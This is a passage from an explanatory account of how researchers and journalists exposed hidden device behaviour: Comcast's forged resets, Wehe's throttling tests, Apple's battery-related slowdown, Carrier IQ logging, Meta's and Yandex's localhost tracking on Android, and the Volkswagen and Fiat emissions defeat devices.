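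The Associated Press (AP) ran its own tests and published the story on October 19 as *Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic* (Svensson, 2007). The reporter chose the King James Bible as the test file because it was a convenient size and free of copyright, according to an AP account on Fox News, *Comcast Blocks Bible From Being Uploaded*. He tried to download it over BitTorrent from computers on Comcast connections near Philadelphia and San Francisco. Two of three attempts failed, and the third started only after ten minutes. AP found no interference on connections from Time Warner Cable, Cablevision and a business provider, or on a Comcast connection near Boston, although an unrelated error had forced it to use a different file in the Boston test.

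The decisive evidence came from recording both ends of the same transfer. Each computer had received reset packets with the other's address, but neither had sent any, so something between them had forged the packets.

EFF got the same result in California and Oregon. Eckersley and colleagues report that each side typically received three to five resets that did not appear in the other side's log. Other networks also carried the traffic, so the team varied the provider at the other end of the connection, using Sonic, AT&T and some overseas companies. In more than a dozen tests, they saw jamming only on incoming connections to Comcast subscribers.

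Topolski also tried a virtual private network (VPN), which disguised his traffic by encrypting it and sent it through another provider. The resets disappeared, EFF reported. Comcast's equipment still carried the data but could no longer recognize it as BitTorrent. Because the VPN also changed the traffic's route, this test alone would not have identified Comcast as the source of the resets. Together with the recordings from both ends and the comparisons between providers, it made a strong case.

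Comcast said it was managing congestion caused by heavy users and only delayed some traffic. Eckersley and colleagues tested the first claim by offering a 500-kilobyte file from a connection that had been idle for a day. The resets still appeared, and the pattern was the same after the user had uploaded about 500 megabytes. They also disputed the word "delay", since a transfer would fail if the file was available only from a Comcast customer.

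Not every suspicion was confirmed. Some customers reported interrupted web downloads, but EFF could not consistently reproduce the interruptions and did not attribute them to Comcast. In April 2008, researchers at the University of Colorado reported signs that Comcast was sending resets into many kinds of traffic. Comcast contacted the researchers about their methods, and they soon said they were reexamining the data with the company's help.

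In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found the practice discriminatory and ordered Comcast to disclose the details and stop by the end of the year, according to WilmerHale's *FCC Issues Long Awaited Comcast Order on Net Neutrality Violation* (2008). Commissioner Robert McDowell dissented, calling the evidence "thin and conflicting", Multichannel News' *FCC Hammers Comcast* reported. He objected that the FCC had not independently confirmed the charges. But Comcast acknowledged in its response to the order that it had used equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine to limit some file-sharing connections, according to Next TV's *Comcast Spells Out How It Will Curb Internet Hogs*. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked the authority to issue it, not because the measurements were wrong.

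### Wehe: a disguised test for anyone's phone

Topolski could read packet logs, which most customers cannot. Wehe, an app from a team led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University, automates the comparison. Apple at first kept the app out of its App Store, according to Northeastern University's *New research shows that, post net neutrality, internet providers are slowing down* (2018).

The researchers record the network traffic of an app such as YouTube. Wehe later replays the recording between the user's phone and the team's own server, first unchanged and then with every 1 changed to a 0 and every 0 to a 1. The packets keep their sizes and timing, but equipment that searches them for identifying text, such as a website's name, no longer finds it. Even encrypted video traffic usually began with the website's name in readable form. The team inverts the bits instead of scrambling them because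 it had found that random data could itself trigger special treatment.

If the provider slows YouTube because of what the packets contain, the original replay should be slower than the inverted one. Wehe divides each replay into at least 100 intervals, measures the speed in each and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any speed *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of measurements at or below *x* in the original replay, and *G*(*x*) the share in the inverted one. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

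*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Suppose that 90 percent of the original measurements are at or below 2 megabits per second, but only 20 percent of the inverted ones are. The gap at that speed is 70 percentage points, or 0.7, far more than chance would normally produce with 100 measurements on each side. Wehe also requires the average speeds to differ by at least 10 percent, and it repeats the pair of replays before reporting a difference to the user.

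A mobile connection can still slow down by chance during a test. To account for this, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) combined 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users, collected between January 2018 and January 2019. Across so many tests, random slowdowns should affect original and inverted replays about equally. A fixed limit makes many users' average speeds cluster at the same value.

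On Sprint's network, for example, speeds for the original YouTube replays clustered near 2 and 10 megabits per second. The inverted replays also clustered near 10, so only the cluster near 2 was specific to recognizable YouTube traffic. That cluster included just 4.8 percent of the tests, perhaps because Sprint applied the limit only to a few uncommon plans. The researchers confirmed the limit in their laboratory with a prepaid Sprint SIM card, and their results for the other three large American carriers also matched the users' data.

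Of 2,735 internet providers in the data, 144 had enough tests to analyze. The study found fixed speed limits at 30 of them, in seven countries, mostly on mobile networks and nearly always for video. The most common limit was 1.5 megabits per second. T-Mobile slowed Netflix streams only after the first 7 megabytes but slowed YouTube from the start. The study found no such limits at providers in France, where the practice was illegal.

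Carriers had defended the limits as protection against overload at busy times. Li and colleagues compared day and night for 71 combinations of provider and app. In 60 of them, they found no sign that the time of day affected throttling. Four had too little data to tell. In the remaining seven, a smaller share of tests showed throttling during busy hours, probably because the network was already too slow for the limit to be visible.

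The researchers also detected Sprint limiting Skype video calls until the autumn of 2018. In October a spokesperson said Sprint did not single out Skype or any other content provider in this way. Laboratory tests in January 2019 found no throttling of Skype, which is weak evidence about the earlier period, but they did find Sprint slowing particular video services.

A poor picture on a phone can be caused by the video app rather than the carrier. Amazon's video app limited itself to 0.6 gigabytes an hour by default on mobile connections, so a VPN did not change its speed at that setting. Netflix also used a lower resolution than the network could support. Li and colleagues separated the two causes by testing with and without a VPN and then turning off the apps' data-saving settings.

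Wehe replays traffic from the researchers' server, so it cannot detect a provider that slows Netflix by recognizing the addresses of Netflix's servers. It also cannot detect a limit triggered by the size and timing of packets, because the inverted copy has the same size and timing. In a later paper, Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues point out that Wehe does not identify which network is responsible for the slowdown, because it measures the whole path between phone and server.

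### Slow iPhones and separate peaks

In December 2017, a Reddit user with a sluggish iPhone 6s ran Geekbench, a processor benchmark, before and after replacing the battery. The score for a single processor core rose from 1,466 to 2,526. This suggested that the phone's speed depended on the battery's condition, but the test covered only one phone and could not show whether the old battery had slowed the processor directly or Apple's software had slowed it in response.

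John Poole, the founder of the company that makes Geekbench, had scores from a large number of phones. On December 18 he published the distributions of iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 scores for different versions of the iOS operating system. Under iOS 10.2, the iPhone 6s scores formed one main peak around the expected value. Under 10.2.1, which Apple released only about a month later, additional peaks appeared at lower scores, and they were larger under 11.2. The iPhone 7 showed no comparable change until 11.2.

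Batteries wear out gradually and at different rates. If wear slowed the processor directly, the scores should have spread into a long tail, from slightly slow to much slower. Instead they formed separate peaks, which meant that many phones with differently worn batteries were running at the same few reduced speeds. Software that chooses from a short list of speed limits would produce that pattern, just as a carrier's fixed limit does in the Wehe data. The timing also suggested software, since batteries do not all deteriorate when a new version of iOS comes out.

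Poole could not control who ran Geekbench, and owners of slow phones may have been more likely to run it. That could make a peak at low scores taller, but would not by itself create one. The iPhone's Low Power Mode also reduces speed to a set level and could produce a peak. But it was already available under iOS 10.2, so it did not explain why new peaks appeared in later versions.

Apple confirmed the slowdown on December 20, saying it had released a feature the previous year for the iPhone 6, 6s and SE and extended it to the iPhone 7 with iOS 11.2. The software smoothed out sudden bursts of work because an old or cold battery sometimes could not supply enough current for them, which made the phone shut down. Apple had told the press in February that iOS 10.2.1 reduced unexpected shutdowns, but not that it did so by slowing phones down. The scores had shown that the limit was deliberate but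 not why it existed, and many users suspected that Apple wanted to sell them new phones. Apple denied this, apologized on December 28 for how it had communicated the change, and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29.

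## Watching logs and network traffic: Carrier IQ and Meta's tracking on Android

Apple's battery feature showed up in benchmark scores because it made phones slower. Software that copies a user's data and sends it somewhere may not noticeably affect performance, so an outsider who suspects it has to examine the phone's logs or network traffic.

### Trevor Eckhart's video

In 2011 more than 141 million phones contained a program by the Californian company Carrier IQ, according to Scientific American's *Is Carrier IQ's Data-Logging Phone Software Helpful or a Hacker's Goldmine?* Phone makers built it in at the request of mobile carriers, which used it to investigate dropped calls, short battery life and similar problems.

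Trevor Eckhart, a systems administrator in Connecticut, read what he said was a Carrier IQ patent filing, which described a program that could access a phone's location, key presses and usage history. He then tested the company's software on an HTC phone running Android. Android keeps a system log, where programs record messages that help developers find faults. Eckhart filmed the log while he used the phone. When he sent himself the text message "Hello world!", those words appeared in the log below entries that mentioned Carrier IQ. The log also showed Google searches he had made over an encrypted connection.

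Eckhart called the program a keylogger, meaning it recorded what people typed, and a rootkit, a loaded term for tracking software installed without the owner's knowledge. Carrier IQ responded with a cease-and-desist demand, which the security writer Bruce Schneier described in *Carrier IQ Spyware* as a panicked threat to sue. The company backed down after Eckhart turned to EFF, but it still denied that its software recorded keystrokes or the content of messages.

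By December 8, Eckhart's 17-minute video had more than 1.7 million views, according to CIO's *What's really going on with Carrier IQ on your phone* (2011). Customers had filed class actions and members of Congress were calling for investigations, but almost nobody had examined the program itself.

### What the program could record

Dan Rosenberg, a security consultant, ran the Carrier IQ program from a Samsung phone through a disassembler, a tool that translates machine code into instructions people can read. He found 12 types of event that Android could report to the program. They covered the phone's location, the web addresses it requested, the apps it ran, the numbers of incoming and outgoing calls, and the buttons the user pressed in the dialer. His list did not include anything the phone's radio chip might report separately.

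The program could record a text message's length, the phone number and whether delivery had succeeded. None of the event types had a field for the text itself, so the program could not record it even if a carrier wanted it to. It also could not record emails, the contents of web pages or anything typed outside the dialer. CIO quotes Rosenberg as explaining that by "cannot" he meant the program would need new code, which someone would have to install on the phone.

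According to Rosenberg, "Hello world!" appeared in the log because of an unrelated mistake by HTC. Its developers had written code that printed incoming messages to the log while they worked on the phone, and HTC had not switched this code off before selling the phone. After further tests with Eckhart, Ashkan Soltani came to a similar conclusion in *Analysis of Carrier IQ Software*. He traced the log entries to a "wrapper layer" that passed information from the phone to Carrier IQ's program and was probably written by HTC and Sprint, the phone's carrier.

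Soltani published samples from the log. When he dialed 911, it recorded the numbers 57, 49 and 49, the standard character codes for 9, 1 and 1. When he searched for a nearby coffee shop, it recorded the full web address, including the word "Coffee". The connection to Google was encrypted, but the wrapper layer had access to the address on the phone itself.

Rosenberg had examined a Samsung phone and Eckhart an HTC phone, so their findings did not have to agree. EFF explained on December 13 that people were using the name "Carrier IQ" for several different things. Apart from the company, it could mean any of three layers of code:

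- the core library, which Carrier IQ wrote and which was on all the phones
- the application around the library, which also contained code by phone makers, carriers or chip makers
- the whole system, including code elsewhere in the phone that supplied the application with data

The two outer layers varied with the phone maker and the carrier. Rosenberg's finding that the library had no place for message texts should therefore apply to the HTC phone too, but his list of what Android reported to the library may not. Carrier IQ and Eckhart could both be telling the truth, because the library did not collect the text of messages but a phone with Carrier IQ was writing it to a log. EFF's concession to the company is more credible because EFF represented Eckhart.

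The company's denial about keystrokes was too broad, however, since Rosenberg had found that the program could record the buttons pressed in the dialer.

### Logged, collected and transmitted

A log entry shows that some program wrote it. To show that Carrier IQ's program collected the data, someone had to examine the program, as Rosenberg did, and to show that the data left the phone, someone had to record the phone's network traffic. Rebecca Bace, a security consultant who had spent several days with Carrier IQ's engineers, told CIO that Eckhart had treated data in his log as if the phone had exported it, even though he had disconnected the phone from the network.

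After a crash, Android could send Google a report containing part of the system log. Soltani recorded one such report, a compressed file of about 63 kilobytes, and documented that text messages, web addresses, dialed digits and locations reached Google this way. Google had probably not expected to receive them. HTC's own crash reporter may have sent the same data to HTC, but Soltani did not have time to test it. Other apps could also read the log if they had permission, and Eckhart wrote one to demonstrate this.

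The table compares the evidence for each kind of data.

| Data | Written to the HTC phone's log | Recordable by Carrier IQ's program | Sent from the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of messages | Yes | No | To Google in a crash report |
| Digits dialed | Yes | Yes | To Google in a crash report; to carriers as statistics, by the company's account |
| Web addresses, including those of encrypted pages | Yes | Yes | To Google in a crash report; to carriers that asked for them |
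| Location | Yes | Yes | To Google in a crash report; to carriers that asked for it |
| Other typing | Not shown | No | Not shown |

It remained uncertain what data the carriers actually received. Each phone had a "profile", a configuration file that selected which data to send and when. Carrier IQ normally wrote the profiles to a carrier's specifications, so EFF called for a complete history of them, which would have shown what each carrier meant to collect. Schneier asked what a carrier could collect if, for example, the FBI requested it. Recording one phone's traffic could not show this, because the carrier could later install a different profile.

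Eckhart was wrong that the program logged keystrokes, except in the dialer. But Carrier IQ confirmed that the program could collect location and browsing activity for carriers, even over a customer's home Wi-Fi. Soltani pointed out that a carrier would not normally see any of a customer's browsing over home Wi-Fi, or the full addresses of encrypted pages on any connection. He argued that Sprint's privacy policy covered only information collected while Sprint was providing its service. Rosenberg thought that all 12 event types could plausibly help fix network problems, but he wanted customers to be able to opt out and questioned whether collecting full web addresses was legal.

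HTC's logging mistake had a clearer legal outcome. In February 2013 the company settled US Federal Trade Commission charges over the debugging code and other security failings. It agreed to patch its phones and undergo independent security assessments for 20 years. AT&T took over Carrier IQ's software and some of its staff at the end of 2015. In 2016 Carrier IQ and several phone makers settled a consumer class action for $9 million.

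### From a web page to an app on the same phone

In 2025, researchers found that Meta was linking Android users' web browsing to their Facebook and Instagram accounts through a connection that never left the phone. Recording the traffic between the phone and the internet would not have been enough to catch this tracking.

The Meta Pixel is a script that website owners add to their pages to measure and target advertising. It stores a cookie called _fbp in the visitor's browser. The cookie contains no name, only an identifier that is different for each website. If the visitor is logged in to Facebook in the same browser, Meta can connect the visit to their account. On phones, most people use the Facebook app instead of logging in through a browser, and Android is supposed to keep apps and browsers from reading each other's data.

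Programs on one device can nevertheless communicate through "localhost", a network address that always refers to the device itself. An app can wait for data on a numbered channel at this address, called a port. Android required only the ordinary permission to use the internet, and browsers let websites' scripts connect without asking the user. Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridges to Self*, describe how Meta used this:

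1. A user who is logged in to the Facebook or Instagram app switches to another program. Within a minute or so, the Meta app starts listening on several localhost ports in the background.
2. The user opens a browser and visits a page that contains the Pixel.
3. The script sends the _fbp identifier to Meta over the internet, together with the page's address and details of what the user did there, such as putting a product in a cart.
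4. The script also sends the identifier to the Meta app through localhost. To do this, it hides the identifier in a connection request of WebRTC, a browser technology designed for video calls.
5. The app forwards the identifier to Meta together with details that identify the user's account.

Suppose a shoe shop's page gives a browser the identifier A, and a clinic's page gives it B. The browser sends Meta only the information that user A looked at boots and user B looked up a treatment. The app then sends Meta both identifiers with the account they belong to, so Meta can link both visits to a named person. Deleting cookies or using the browser's Incognito mode doesn't prevent this, because the app links the new identifiers to the account at the next visit.

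The Russian internet company Yandex moved identifiers in the opposite direction. Its Metrica script, which website owners use to analyze their traffic, contacted Yandex apps such as Maps and Browser through localhost. The apps replied with the phone's advertising ID and other device identifiers, and the script sent them to Yandex's servers.

Yandex's method could also have exposed users' browsing to other apps, because some of its localhost requests were unencrypted and named the website the user was visiting. The researchers wrote a test app that listened on the same ports and collected the addresses of the sites they opened, even in private browsing mode. They found no other company's app doing this.

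### How researchers caught it

Web developers had noticed part of Meta's method months earlier without knowing what it was. A developer named Dermot asked on Meta's forum why the Pixel was trying to reach localhost. His client's Android app displayed pages from a website that used the Pixel, and Android reported an error because it blocks unencrypted connections from apps by default. Another developer replied that he had seen failed localhost connections since at least September 2024. Meta did not answer such questions, according to *Disclosure*, the web page where the researchers announced their findings in June 2025.

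The complaints stopped that autumn, when Meta moved to WebRTC. Vlummens and colleagues suspect that developers no longer noticed the connections because Chrome's usual debugging tools do not show them.

The researchers, from universities and institutes in Belgium, Spain and the Netherlands, discovered the tracking at the end of January 2025. They then had an automated browser visit the 100,000 most popular websites, accept cookies wherever a site asked, and record every attempt to contact localhost. In April 2025, Meta's Pixel made such attempts on 17,223 sites when the browser connected from New York and on 15,677 from Frankfurt. Yandex's script did so on 1,312 and 1,260 sites, respectively.

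The team revisited the affected sites without accepting any cookies. About three quarters of the sites with Meta's tracking and more than four fifths of those with Yandex's still contacted localhost. These counts are lower bounds, since the browser visited only each site's home page and some sites may have recognized it as a bot. Meta's Pixel is on an estimated 5.8 million websites, and Yandex's Metrica is on about 3 million.

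The type of device triggered the tracking. When the automated browser presented itself as an Android phone, 17,368 sites visited from New York used WebRTC to contact localhost, compared with 385 a month later when it presented itself as a Windows computer. The researchers saw no such tracking on iPhones, although a test app showed it was technically possible. Apple allows apps to run in the background only for certain purposes, which may explain why neither company tried it.

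To test whether Meta's apps received the _fbp identifier from web pages and forwarded it to the company, Vlummens and colleagues installed the apps on modified phones, opened pages with the scripts and watched the ports. They captured the request in which Meta's app forwarded the identifier. Examining the scripts or the apps' code alone would not have shown that the identifier reached an app. In May 2025 the Meta Pixel began sending it to six additional ports, but none of the Meta apps that the team tested was listening on them. Meta's Threads app contained code for listening, but the team never saw it listen.

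They dated the tracking with the HTTP Archive, a public project that stores monthly records of what millions of websites load. Yandex's localhost requests first appeared there in February 2017, so its method had run for more than eight years. Meta's began in September 2024 and lasted about nine months.

Automated app tests were unlikely to reveal either method. They usually run one app at a time for minutes or hours. On one test phone, a Yandex app waited about three days before it started listening, a delay set by Yandex's server. Meta's apps started much sooner, but only in the background, and automated tests normally keep the app on the screen. Even a listening app would have received nothing unless someone also opened a page with the right script.

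### Browser fixes and lawsuits

The researchers told Google privately in March 2025, and other browser makers in April and May. They did not approach Meta and Yandex first because they considered the tracking intentional abuse rather than a defect the companies would want to fix. In May, Chrome's developers announced they would disable the WebRTC technique Meta was using. Around May 17, Meta updated the Pixel with the version that used the six new ports and did not depend on that technique. The timing suggests that Meta was preparing a way around the fix, though the researchers did not see the new version work.

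Chrome 137, which Google released on May 26, blocked the ports and the original technique, at first for only some users. Mozilla planned similar blocks for Firefox, and DuckDuckGo added a few missing Yandex addresses to its browser's blocklist. Brave already blocked both companies' scripts. In October 2025, Chrome began asking users for permission before a website could contact localhost. This requirement did not yet cover WebRTC by default, and Vlummens and colleagues found other ways around it, though no website appeared to be using them.

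Meta and Yandex stopped using the method on June 3, 2025, the day the researchers made their findings public. When the team repeated its visits from New York that month, the number of sites using WebRTC to contact localhost had fallen from 17,368 to 437. According to Levine (2026), in *Meta Android Localhost Tracking Lawsuit Moves Forward*, Meta announced that it had "decided to pause" the method. *Disclosure* states that the researchers did not know why Meta had stopped that day, but reporters had asked both companies for comment the day before.

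MediaPost's *Judge Questions Whether Android Users Consented To Meta Tracking* reports that a Californian user sued Meta on the day of the announcement and that other users joined. They also sued Google for designing Android in a way that allowed the tracking. Meta argued that users had agreed to the tracking by accepting its privacy policy. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in May 2026, Courthouse News reported. She found that a reasonable user would not take the policy to mean that Meta would "perfectly match" Android browsing to accounts by opening a back door into its apps. A general statement that a company combines data may therefore not count as disclosing a particular way of doing it.

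Lin let wiretapping, invasion of privacy and negligence claims against Meta proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google Fail to Escape Data Leak Suit Over Android Flaw* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Battles Android Users Over 'Secret' Tracking* (2026) reports that Meta repeated its consent argument in July. On November 2, Lin dismissed one of the claims against Meta and let the others continue, according to Levine. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so no court has yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

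Vlummens and colleagues conclude that both companies violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because people could not give informed consent to a method that neither company had described. In December 2026, the Dutch foundation SOMI (2026) announced a collective action against Meta in France that covers the localhost tracking.

### What encryption and servers hide

Someone who records a phone's traffic from outside can usually see which servers it contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but encryption hides the content. The final step of Meta's method would have looked like a Facebook app's routine contact with Facebook.

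Vlummens and colleagues could read the content because they controlled the phones. They used Frida, a tool that alters a program while it runs, to disable the checks that keep others from intercepting an app's encrypted connections. This was not enough for Yandex, whose app encrypted the identifiers separately before handing them to the script. The researchers had to use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find where the app assembled the reply, and then copy the data just before the app encrypted it.

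The team also searched the apps' traffic for values it knew, such as the email addresses and phone numbers it had assigned to the test phones, and for common scrambled versions of them. This search can miss a value that an app has encrypted with its own key. Yandex's script was so heavily obfuscated that the researchers never worked out exactly which events triggered it, although loading the page was enough.

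None of these techniques works once the data is on the company's servers. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of how websites set up the Pixel, describes how Meta also collects Facebook cookies and details people enter in web forms, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Meta matches these to accounts with an unpublished algorithm. An outsider can record an email address leaving the browser, but not what Meta matches it to or how often the match is right. Researchers could detect the localhost tracking because it needed an app on the user's phone. If Meta had inferred the same links on its servers from data it already received, researchers would have had no connection to intercept.

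Companies can also change what a device does without updating its software. Yandex's apps downloaded the list of ports and how long to wait before starting from the company's servers, and Carrier IQ's program followed whichever profile the carrier had installed. Two phones with identical software could therefore send different data, so a recording that shows nothing suspicious on one phone is weak evidence about the others.

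## Reading engine firmware: how Volkswagen's software recognized the emissions test

When Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its diesels had a defeat device, the public learned very little about how it worked. Felix Domke, an independent researcher who drove a 2013 Volkswagen Sharan, looked for the device in his own car. By the end of the year he had found the code that switched the car's exhaust treatment between two modes, as he explained in *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015).

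The code runs on the engine control unit, a computer that reads the engine's sensors and controls the fuel injection, air supply and exhaust treatment. Domke would have had to open the unit to copy its firmware, so instead of using the one in his car, he bought a similar one from a Passat on eBay for about 150 euros. The chip's read protection required a password, but he found a way to start it in a mode where the protection was off. This method failed on the only other unit he tried, which had a different chip.

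The firmware contained no readable text to search for. Domke started from the messages that a car's components send one another, because he already knew the format of some of them. From these he could find, for example, the steering wheel angle and then every function that used it. His biggest help was a symbol file, which lists the names and addresses of the variables in one version of the firmware.

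The symbol file was for a different firmware version than the one in Domke's car, and many people who saw his talk asked whether this invalidated his findings. Domke replied, with some irritation, that copying names from one version to another is routine. He looked for code that was identical in both versions, copied the names over, and checked each match against the surrounding code.

He also checked his reading of the code against the car. He recorded about 50 of the control unit's internal variables per second through the diagnostic port while the car ran on rollers. As long as the car followed the European test cycle, it injected an acceptable amount of urea solution into the exhaust. When it left the cycle, the injection stopped at once.

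Domke cautioned that the car still injected urea in road mode, though apparently not when the catalyst was too cool. He had not worked out how much less it injected overall. He had established that the two modes calculated the dose differently, and he had identified the exact conditions that made the car switch between them.

### Documents traded by car tuners

Domke then joined computer scientists from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California San Diego on the larger study by Contag and colleagues, published in 2017. The study covered the EDC17, a control unit made by the German supplier Bosch and used in all the cars implicated in the Volkswagen scandal.

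Most of the firmware came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. The team got the rest from car tuners, enthusiasts who change an engine's settings to get more power. Tuners also trade symbol files and Bosch's "function sheets", which describe the firmware in block diagrams and some explanatory text. The sheets for one Volkswagen control unit run to 8,771 pages. Kirill Levchenko, who led the work in San Diego, said, "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view" (UC San Diego, *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests*, 2017).

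The researchers could not be certain that the documents were genuine, because Bosch had not supplied them. The function sheets all had a Bosch copyright notice and showed no sign of alteration, but a forger could have achieved both. As a stronger check, the researchers compared the key diagrams, including the one for test detection, with the code in the firmware and found that they matched. A forged diagram would have had to agree with working code, much of which came from Volkswagen's website. The team also confirmed that each symbol file belonged to its firmware image before using it.

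### The acoustic condition

Volkswagen's monitor appears in the function sheets as the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is Volkswagen. It outputs a single variable that equals 1 in test mode and 0 in normal driving. Contag and colleagues infer from the name and the earliest uses that Bosch introduced the condition to alter fuel injection, which affects how loudly a diesel engine knocks. The condition kept its name as it took on other functions.

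In the version with seven test profiles, the monitor works as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the coolant, fuel and oil are each between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 meters above sea level. If so, it sets the variable to 1.
2. During the drive, it measures the time *t* since the car first exceeded a certain low speed, and the distance *d* the car has covered.
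3. For each of the seven profiles, it looks up the shortest and the longest distance that would be consistent with a test at time *t*. Two curves store these limits as a handful of points, and the software draws straight lines between them.
4. If *d* is outside the limits of a profile, the software sets that profile's flip-flop, a one-bit memory that stays set for the rest of the drive.
5. Once all seven flip-flops are set, the variable changes to 0 and the car goes into its road mode.

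If *Lᵢ* and *Uᵢ* are the lower and upper curves of profile *i*, the drive still counts as a possible test at time *t* as long as at least one profile satisfies

*Lᵢ*(*s*) ≤ *d*(*s*) ≤ *Uᵢ*(*s*) for every moment *s* up to *t*.

Almost any start below 2,000 meters met the first condition, so nearly every trip began in clean mode, as expected of a monitor that errs only toward assuming a test.

The US city test covers 17.77 kilometers in 1,877 seconds, an average of 34 kilometers per hour. At that speed, a car covers about 5.7 kilometers in the first 600 seconds. A car on a highway at a steady 100 kilometers per hour covers 16.7 kilometers in the same time, about 11 kilometers more. The profile for the city test allows a deviation of at most 4.2 kilometers, so the software rules out that test.

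Suppose the driver then stops at a rest area and leaves the engine running. After 1,877 seconds the car has covered 16.7 kilometers, only about one kilometer short of the official distance, so it is back within the limits. But the flip-flop has already recorded the earlier deviation, so returning to the limits makes no difference. Even then, the car may not be in its road mode yet, because the software switches only after it has ruled out every profile. The profile for the US highway test is much looser, allowing a deviation of up to 16.1 kilometers.

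The limits need some slack because no human driver can match the speed profile perfectly on the rollers. But a standardized test always covers nearly the same distance in the same time, which few ordinary drives do. This may also explain why NOx emissions rose in CARB's 2015 laboratory cycle. That cycle repeated the second part of the official test, so the car drove at the test's speeds but had covered a different distance at each moment than in the official test.

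The monitor became more elaborate over the years. Until about May 2007 it had no curves, and a car left test mode when it had run for a certain time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, or when the engine had made a certain number of revolutions. Function sheets from 2007 and 2008 have five profiles, those from 2009 have seven, and later firmware had ten.

The last three of the ten profiles in one Passat's firmware included a steering check. If the driver held the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from center for a full second, the software ruled those profiles out, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering. With this check, the curves could be much looser, and one of them fits ten known test cycles. Without it, a curve that loose would also have kept many cars in clean mode on ordinary drives.

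An automatic search found the steering check in only four firmware images, all apparently released on December 3, 2014. Volkswagen's firmware from that month matched 17 known test cycles, while firmware from any other month matched at most eight. The 17 included the WLTP, a test that the EU did not require until 2017.

CARB was already investigating by then, and Volkswagen was blaming technical faults, an explanation that doesn't fit with a more refined test detector. Domke's second talk, *Software Defined Emissions*, covered how Volkswagen changed its detection code during the EPA's investigation.

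### What changed in the engine

Other parts of the firmware read the acoustic condition and use it to choose between two sets of values. For example, the software can add a fixed correction to the amount of fuel injected when the car is in test mode, and a correction that depends on engine speed when it is on the road.

The condition could also change how much exhaust the engine feeds back into its air intake. This exhaust gas recirculation greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the company had to guarantee 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road reduced soot and made the filter last longer, but it increased NOx.

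In a function sheet from June 2005, only two of the engine's subsystems used the acoustic condition. Urea dosing began using it in May 2008, and by 2009 ten subsystems used it in some control units.

The West Virginia road study had left open several innocent explanations, such as an undersized catalyst or exhaust that was too cool. Some may have contributed to the emissions, and catalyst temperature apparently did, judging by Domke's own log. But protecting an engine gives no reason to compare the distance driven with the US city test. The curves showed that someone had designed the cars to behave differently in a test, while road measurements could show only how much more the cars polluted than they should.

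### CurveDiff

Reading one firmware image by hand takes weeks or months, and Volkswagen had released hundreds. Contag and colleagues therefore built CurveDiff, a program that automatically searches an image for test profiles. It uses static analysis because the researchers could not easily run the firmware outside a control unit.

CurveDiff starts from the small function that looks up a value on a curve. This function belongs to the control unit's operating system, so it is present in every image and hardly changes between versions. The firmware uses it for many harmless purposes as well. To find the suspicious uses, CurveDiff traces where the values in each lookup come from and where the results go, and picks out pairs of lookups that meet three requirements:

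- Both use the same input, which in a test profile is the time.
- They use different curves.
- Their results end up in the same comparison, which checks whether a third value, the distance, lies between them.

It then extracts the two curves and compares them with published test cycles. The cycles specify speeds, so CurveDiff adds these up into distances. A cycle matches if its distance stays between the curves for the first 90 percent of the test. The researchers left out the last 10 percent because some profiles stop shortly before the test does, when a change of mode would hardly affect the measured emissions.

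This approach does not need symbol files, which are hard to get for a particular firmware image. It also produces evidence that is hard to explain away, because the output is a pair of curves with a known emissions test running between them.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 images. Twenty exceeded the seven-minute time limit and the disassembler failed on 19, which left 924. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, or 44 percent. A typical image took less than two minutes, which the researchers estimated was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

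Only 333 of the 406 images had at least one active profile. In the other 73, the code was present but the limits were impossible to satisfy, for instance because the longest permitted distance was zero. All firmware for the Amarok pickup from April 2013 was like this, but a month later the model's profiles were active. An auditor therefore can't tell from the instructions alone whether a car cheats, and also has to read the numbers that the carmaker entered.

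The researchers also checked whether the test detection had any effect. In 268 images it could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and in 247 of those they confirmed that it changed the values the engine used. They checked only this subsystem, so more images may contain working defeat devices.

The 44 percent can't be used to estimate how many Volkswagens cheated, because the sample consisted of whatever was on the repair website and in the tuners' collections, and one car model can account for many images. CurveDiff also found matches to official tests in firmware dated as late as October 2016, more than a year after Volkswagen's admission. These matches show that the monitor was still there, but they don't prove the cars were still cheating, since other settings may have disabled its effects.

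### The Fiat timer

On February 2, 2016, Fiat Chrysler said its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run the emission controls only during one. A week later, the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accused the company of exceeding emission limits with the Fiat 500X, which the group had tested on rollers. The car had the same type of Bosch control unit as the Volkswagens, so Contag and colleagues bought a copy of its firmware from a tuning site and looked for the acoustic condition. They found neither the condition nor any test curves.

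They found a timer. Like the Volkswagen Jetta in the road study, the Fiat stores NOx on a catalyst, which fills up within 30 to 300 seconds and then needs cleaning with extra fuel. Cleaning it less often saves fuel and spares the particulate filter, but more NOx escapes. The firmware has two sets of rules for when to start a cleaning, labeled "homologation" (the official approval of a vehicle for sale) and "real driving" in the function sheet.

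The homologation rules can start a catalyst cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine starts, and only until the engine has burned 1.3 liters of fuel. After that, only the real-driving rules can start one, and the car cleans its catalyst less often. The official European test at the time lasted just under 20 minutes.

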